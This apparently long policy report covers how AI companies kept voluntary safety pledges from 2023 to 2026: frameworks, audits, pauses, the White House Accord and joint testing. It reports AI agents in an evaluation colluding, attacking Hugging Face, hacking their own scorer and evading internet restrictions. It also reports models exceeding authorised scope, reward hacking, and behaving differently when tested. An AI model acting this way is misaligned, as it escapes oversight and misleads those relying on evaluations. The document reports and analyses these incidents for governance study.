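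| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Late | Nvidia, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Never, as of December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nvidia probably published its framework no more than a few weeks late. METR (2025) had counted the framework by March 2025, though an earlier version of the list, which already included a draft from xAI, did not. xAI had only that draft until August 2025. IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says eight of 20 companies broke the promise, apparently because it counts IBM and Samsung as failures.

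All six accepted the deadline by name, so they would have a weak excuse for missing it if, as some might say, they don't build frontier models, which the signatories defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Two of the six still had not caught up by June 2026, the cutoff for evidence in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The *AI Safety Index* found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Mistral signed the Paris Call five months later.

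### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework was only part of what the companies had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported a week after the French summit that most of the original 16 companies had failed on at least one component. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta, even though Meta had published a framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood that December. Nine had capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but these were not all the same companies. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions only for deployment, and Nvidia only for development. Just six companies had all three elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So a year and a half after Seoul, six of the 20 signatories had put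 in writing the central commitment they had all made.

The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026 four of those six companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Anthropic changed its pledge when it adopted a new policy in February 2026. The institute's index does not cover the other two companies, Microsoft and G42.

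It is debatable whether these four companies have broken the Seoul commitments. The signatories allowed for their approaches to "evolve", including their approach to thresholds, if they explained the changes publicly. But the promise not to deploy a model above the thresholds contains no exception for what competitors do, and some of the companies have now added such an exception to their own policies.

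SaferAI, the French non-profit that later signed the Paris Call, examined the wording of the 12 frameworks in much more detail. Its *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

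SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that airlines and nuclear operators built up over decades. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The worst failing common to the companies was in looking for unfamiliar dangers, where none scored above 10%. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

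A well-written framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. SaferAI cites xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. xAI's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, no longer included those thresholds, although METR still lists xAI among the companies with some form of threshold.

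### The G7 code and the Chinese pledges

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. The sixth covers the security of model weights, the area where companies scored lowest on the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that companies did not sign the code as they did the White House commitments. A company that ignores the code has therefore not clearly broken a promise.

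Companies that file a report with the OECD are in a different position because they have made public statements about their own practices. Wang and colleagues recommend a standard, regular report for all such pledges, showing which action meets which promise. The OECD's questionnaire comes close to that, although nobody judges the answers.

Anthropic has a public page that lists its actions under each of its promises, including those to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. Wang and colleagues praise the page but do not treat it as proof of compliance. They disagree with some other companies' accounts of their own compliance. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, whereas the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

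None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies, as Mistral and Inflection show. Still, all three Chinese signatories failed, compared with five of the other 17 even on the stricter count. Three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion about why.

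Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul. According to a Carnegie article described in an earlier version of the METR list, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have made AI Safety Commitments at home that mirror the Seoul text. Outsiders have had little to check them against, since none of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published a framework by June 2026. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought that the ratings of all three mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. They described leaving the most severe risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Obeying the law doesn't show people abroad how a company would handle a dangerous model, though a Chinese executive might argue that it is a firmer commitment than a pledge.

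### The AI Safety Index

The index is broader than the other audits because it grades companies' safety practices whether or not they promised them. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

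| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
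| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers whether a company has a credible strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. Every company did better on sharing information than on this, which suggests that disclosing risks is easier than planning for the worst ones.

Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower overall grade in July than in December, and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The grades alone are weak evidence of this. The experts weigh the indicators at their own discretion, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects a change at the company or in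 the experts' judgment. The weakened pause pledges are better evidence, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is also a poor guide to its score on the index. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, scored 0.87 on the institute's numerical scale. Three signatories, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, scored 0.88, 0.65 and 0.33 respectively.

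### Silent companies and talkative ones

All these audits depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. A company with strict security could score zero on protecting model weights because its legal department is cautious, while one with lax security could score well because it has a good communications team. SaferAI's researchers accept that they may underrate companies of the first kind and overrate those of the second. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

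At Seoul, companies promised to "provide public transparency" on how they implement their other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. A signatory that published nothing has broken that promise, even if it is careful in private.

That reply applies to much less of the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They defend their method on the grounds that the pledges were public and prominent, the companies say they favour transparency, and a company can raise its score by publishing more. These are good reasons for companies to disclose more, but a score of zero for the security of model weights is still not evidence of poor security.

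The seven indicators on public reporting are therefore the fairest test, since a company that doesn't report on them has broken its commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five reported safety evaluations that met the standard: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The opposite error, overrating a company that discloses a lot, is harder to rule out. OpenAI received all three points for red-teaming, but in July 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the tests of its GPT-4o model. "We basically failed at the process", the whistleblower said, as Transformer reported. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports in order to treat all companies alike, so testimony of this kind could not lower a score.

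The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June 2026. Soon afterwards, three of the top four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, disclosed their hacking incidents. The incidents show that a C+ does not mean a company can keep its agents inside a test environment. They do not show that high grades go to dangerous companies, because these developers run some of the most capable agents and disclosed what happened. A company with a lower grade might have had a similar accident and said nothing.

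Testing the models directly avoids some of this. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which fits their rank in the index, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind was third in the index, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash model exploited loopholes in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best. Google's newer Gemini 4 models came first at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. Results like these depend on the model and the test, and they can't show whether a company limits access to its weights or would halt a dangerous training run.

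Auditors who rely on documents also disagree with one another. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI looked only at commitments in the frameworks, where Meta was more explicit about how a catastrophe might unfold. AI Lab Watch also considered what companies did elsewhere. Neither is wrong, but a headline that a company "scored 20% on safety" means very little without the method.

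An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could better judge whether it has kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how such a reviewer might proceed. Grading each commitment as written is simple, but vague wording leaves the grade open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a contractor could first translate the framework into specific controls, such as a required sign-off before release, for the reviewer to check. Staff would also find these controls easier to follow than general promises.

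### Whether the pledges changed anything

Even a perfect audit of this kind would not show whether a company's promise changed its behavior. Suppose a developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. It would get the same score whether it ran those tests because of its pledge or because its lawyers, customers or own researchers insisted.

Wang and colleagues' study is particularly weak evidence of whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, although they never claimed to measure this. Their automated searches looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did. A company could therefore earn points for things it was already doing. The researchers want future signatories to report after six months on what they have done, partly to clarify whether the commitments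 had any effect.

The best evidence that voluntary commitments have an effect comes from the Seoul pledge, which probably led some companies to write safety frameworks. Three of the original 16 companies had detailed policies before the pledge, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, weeks after the deadline, 12 companies had them. Some of the nine newcomers might have published anyway, as investors and legislators took more interest in the subject. But it is hard to believe that Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft would all have done so by the same date without a promise and the prospect of embarrassment at a summit.

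It is much less certain whether the commitments made any model safer. Finding out would require a record of what each company did before it signed, and a comparison with similar companies that did not sign. Nobody collected that record at the time, and most of the leading Western developers signed, which leaves few companies for comparison.

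## What happened to company promises under competition

It is easier to tell whether a promise changes a company's behaviour when keeping it would hurt the company. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety framework it adopted in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to wait. In the original wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".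 Anthropic revised the policy in 2024 but kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic kept its promise while the cost was manageable. In May 2025 it activated the third safety level for some of its models, after building classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining its later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards and called the cost reasonable.

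On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no general promise to pause. Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic argued that the world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

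Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. It had also hoped that evidence from the thresholds would persuade governments to act, but in Washington this mostly hadn't happened. Finally, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that said the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

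Anthropic could have nominally kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between the promise and its competitive position.

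### A pause that depends on rivals

The new policy still contains promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
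| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has safeguards that are weak or that nobody outside can assess. Neither promise to delay would apply in that case. Anthropic would still have to publish a report on the risks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would also both have to approve if its case for continuing relied heavily on the danger from other companies' models. These are real procedural constraints, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance would have to approve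 the decision.

OpenAI had already made an exception for competitors in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's appendix sets no such minimum, although the minimum is low if the rival has almost no safeguards. However, Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, which is when a delay would hurt it least.

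Critics paid less attention to these details than to Anthropic's change of mind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called the new version the most significant update to the policy so far.

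Anthropic announced the change openly, and its point about a lone pause is serious. But people valued the old pledge because it was supposed to hold even when rivals were less careful. A promise to pause only when no rival is close behind offers little protection in a close race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix.

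### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three days later, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face from inside a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

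Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A promise to report accidents within a day or two would not have helped, because OpenAI did not know it had had one.

Several companies then held back work that they had planned to do.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | Stated reason |
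|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its own models' break-ins during tests |
| By mid-September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
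| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round internet restrictions during training |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for safeguards |

Axios reported in August that OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) used to prepare models for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The second pause followed a new escape on 20 September, although the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

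The pauses were costly, but OpenAI also had an interest in them, because customers are unlikely to give agents access to their computers if the developer can't control them. OpenAI had the same interest before July, but the attack seems to have changed its estimate of the danger. None of the reasons in the table is a legal order or a rival's promise.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case than the others. OpenAI shelved the model before its public release after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. The attack in July had probably made OpenAI's staff more alert to this kind of failure. Even so, the company gave up a release because of a test result, which is roughly how frontier safety frameworks are supposed to work.

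### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the whole industry should improve its models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every developer to act as though the incident had happened to it.

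He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to study in the weak models of the time. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
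2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step only. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. One option he raised was a system of checkpoints, under which a model that reached a certain capability could not advance further without evidence that it was safe, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

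Employees of AI companies also wanted a slower pace, and Amodei's essay links to their letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Staff have some power over these companies because they are hard to replace. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He said that after a few such conversations, those companies became much more interested in those practices. This mechanism is plausible, though recruits have reason to flatter a new employer about its principles.

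Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. This is the clearest case in which one company's promise led to another's, though Altman had other reasons too. He wrote on X that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we’ve had at OpenAI in recent weeks", the same weeks that followed the Hugging Face attack (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

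Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Mark Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. He accepted that a company should sometimes wait, but wanted each company to decide for itself. This works as long as the developer with the most dangerous model is also willing to delay it. Amodei argues for coordination because competition makes developers less willing to delay.

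Politicians were less receptive than most of the executives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. He also mentioned a suspicion that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing. The suspicion has some basis, because a leading company could benefit from an agreement that slows everyone, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. However, opening the company to outside evaluators would be strange if the only aim were publicity, because they might find something embarrassing.

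### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
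- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The passage about hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. The external audit resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but the Accord has no equivalent of the other two. None of the four layers limits the pace of development or requires an auditor to publish anything. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they did not create a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different examinations.

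*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. This modest text could attract people who had disagreed about pacing two weeks earlier. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". It gave Trump a response to the incidents without a regulator or a slowdown, and the companies got his endorsement of the idea that each of them "is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

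### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began to carry out its September pledge within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators*, which the company published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started work there. It cited the Accord as well as the pledge, but the pledge came first, so the Accord probably had little to do with the team's arrival.

The negotiations had been difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report on CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

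Under the final arrangement, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted text.

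Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a planned intermediate tier will also have less access, but they will be able to publish without approval. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, which has more reason than most to want to know how developers supervise their agents.

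*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the September pledge as granting permanent access. By December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but argued that neither gave them full employee-like access, because protecting intellectual property made it expensive and inconvenient.

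Excluding model architecture gives evaluators less access than many employees have, but a more serious limitation is that evaluators have no power to stop anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. METR clearly helps with observation, and its right to challenge redactions in public puts some pressure on Anthropic to justify itself. If Anthropic ignores a warning, METR can tell the public but can't delay a model. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, and OpenAI will choose its own.

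Still, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This gives outsiders evidence beyond Amodei's word for the concern about self-improvement that he had raised in September.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and that it would wait longer if its safety work was still unsatisfactory. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including some leaders of capabilities research, are due to join them, according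 to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei insisted that no safety incident had prompted the delay. This makes it the best example of a company slowing down in advance, although his September essay shows how much the attack on Hugging Face had influenced him. The announcement came in the same month as Anthropic's stock market debut, so the company now had to explain the delay to public shareholders. Investors did not immediately punish it, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading proves little.

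Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. He described the shorter wait as an experiment and said the company might extend it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that rapid self-improvement might take six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total. Anthropic could reply that the six-week training delay comes on top of this and that even a short wait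 stops a new model from being put to work immediately on its successor. But the company chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants for everyone. This follows the same reasoning as in February, that Anthropic will accept a bigger sacrifice if its rivals have to make it too.

### Has anyone slowed down together?

As far as the public record shows, no coordinated slowdown had taken place by early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, but each did so because of its own incidents, and neither had agreed to stay paused for as long as the other did. Altman matched the pledge on evaluators, but that pledge concerns inspection. The Accord commits six companies to audits and does not address the speed of development. Amodei describes Anthropic's latest steps as unilateral.

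These five months offer considerable support for the view that self-restraint works. Two of the leading developers gave up training time and OpenAI abandoned a release, though no law required either. After one company made a promise, its main rival made it too, and evaluators moved in soon afterwards. Anthropic later delayed a model even though nothing had gone wrong. It had argued in February that pausing alone might make the world less safe, but by November it had begun a six-week pause of its own.

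The opposing view is that companies held back only after harm had occurred, and the order of events mostly supports it. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause when there had been no serious accident and competition was the main concern. The pauses began after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another escape in September, and only after that escape did the company pause more broadly. Even the November delay came from a company whose chief executive had cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

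Learning from accidents is reasonable when they are small, as this one was. It is much less reassuring if Amodei is right about what a similar swarm could do within a year, because the first large accident would happen before companies adopted the restraint it prompted. In his November essay, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. One developer that refuses to comply could endanger the public even if the others are careful, and nothing the companies have signed so far would stop it.

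## Joint testing, shared science and incident reports

Governments and companies have worked together more successfully on testing methods, reviews of the evidence and warnings about threats. None of this work requires a developer to slow down, which may be why it has continued despite changes in governments and the themes of summits.

### A network for comparing tests

In November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar offices formed an international network that did not include China. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

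In December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They dropped "safety" from the name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation, though the joint exercises had been about that science from the start.

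| Date | What the teams tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

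In the first exercise, a pilot, the teams ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well their tools could work together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that the teams documented their methods, debugged the code and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. The teams published lessons about how to run a joint test, not about how safe the model was.

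A model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets at each problem, how the prompts are worded and who grades the answers. Suppose two institutes give the same model 100 hacking problems, but one allows a single attempt at each and the other allows ten. The second institute will probably conclude that the model is more capable. If a government ever restricted models above a certain score, a developer would have good reason to prefer the first institute.

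The second exercise covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The aim was a shared way to test models across many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Telugu if its developer did most of the safety training in English. Translation also makes results harder to compare, because a question can become easier or vaguer in another language, and somebody fluent has to judge the answer. Countries that build no frontier models can therefore contribute fluent speakers to judge answers, whom the leading developers may lack.

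Agents are even harder to test because they plan, use tools and take many steps, so a slightly different time limit or web page early on can change everything the agent does afterwards. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

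Official accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participants, and the United States is not among them. Those nine can still improve their methods, but most frontier developers answer to the US government, which apparently took part in neither exercise.

### Testing a model before its release

Institutes can run joint exercises on models anyone can download, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The American institute, CAISI, signed three agreements in May 2026 under which it can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

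Access to versions without safeguards lets testers measure what a model could do if somebody got round its refusals. An ordinary model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it shows that the refusal works but not whether the model could carry out the task.

No federal law obliges a developer to sign an agreement with CAISI, and the executive order of June 2026 left early access voluntary. A developer that signs can still decline to supply a less restricted version of its model. If CAISI's testers found something alarming, officials could press the company to delay release, and a company that sells to the government might listen, but the agreement would not let officials block the release.

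The American terms also change with US politics. CIO Dive reports that CAISI updated them to include directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A later administration could change the priorities again. Because CAISI tests for national security purposes, other countries may not learn much from the results.

Britain's institute relies on developers' cooperation too. It has built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in the spring of 2026. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cited that result to a congressional subcommittee as evidence that agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own. So a British government test informed American legislators, though the two countries have no treaty on testing.

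### Two scientific panels

Governments at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. The second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, who make no policy recommendations. Outside specialists review early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to senior researchers, an international advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

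The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or the Chinese developers. Governments give their views through the advisory panel. The countries invited to the Bletchley summit can nominate members, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN, and the panel is supposed to promote the findings in its members' countries, according to the UK government. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

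The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, including China, India, France, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. Its decision probably made little difference to the text, since American researchers helped write it and American companies reviewed it. Backing the report does not commit a government to its findings, but without US backing, officials in Washington can more easily treat it as other countries' work.

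It found that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. This is a problem for the testing network because two institutes might agree on a score that is wrong.

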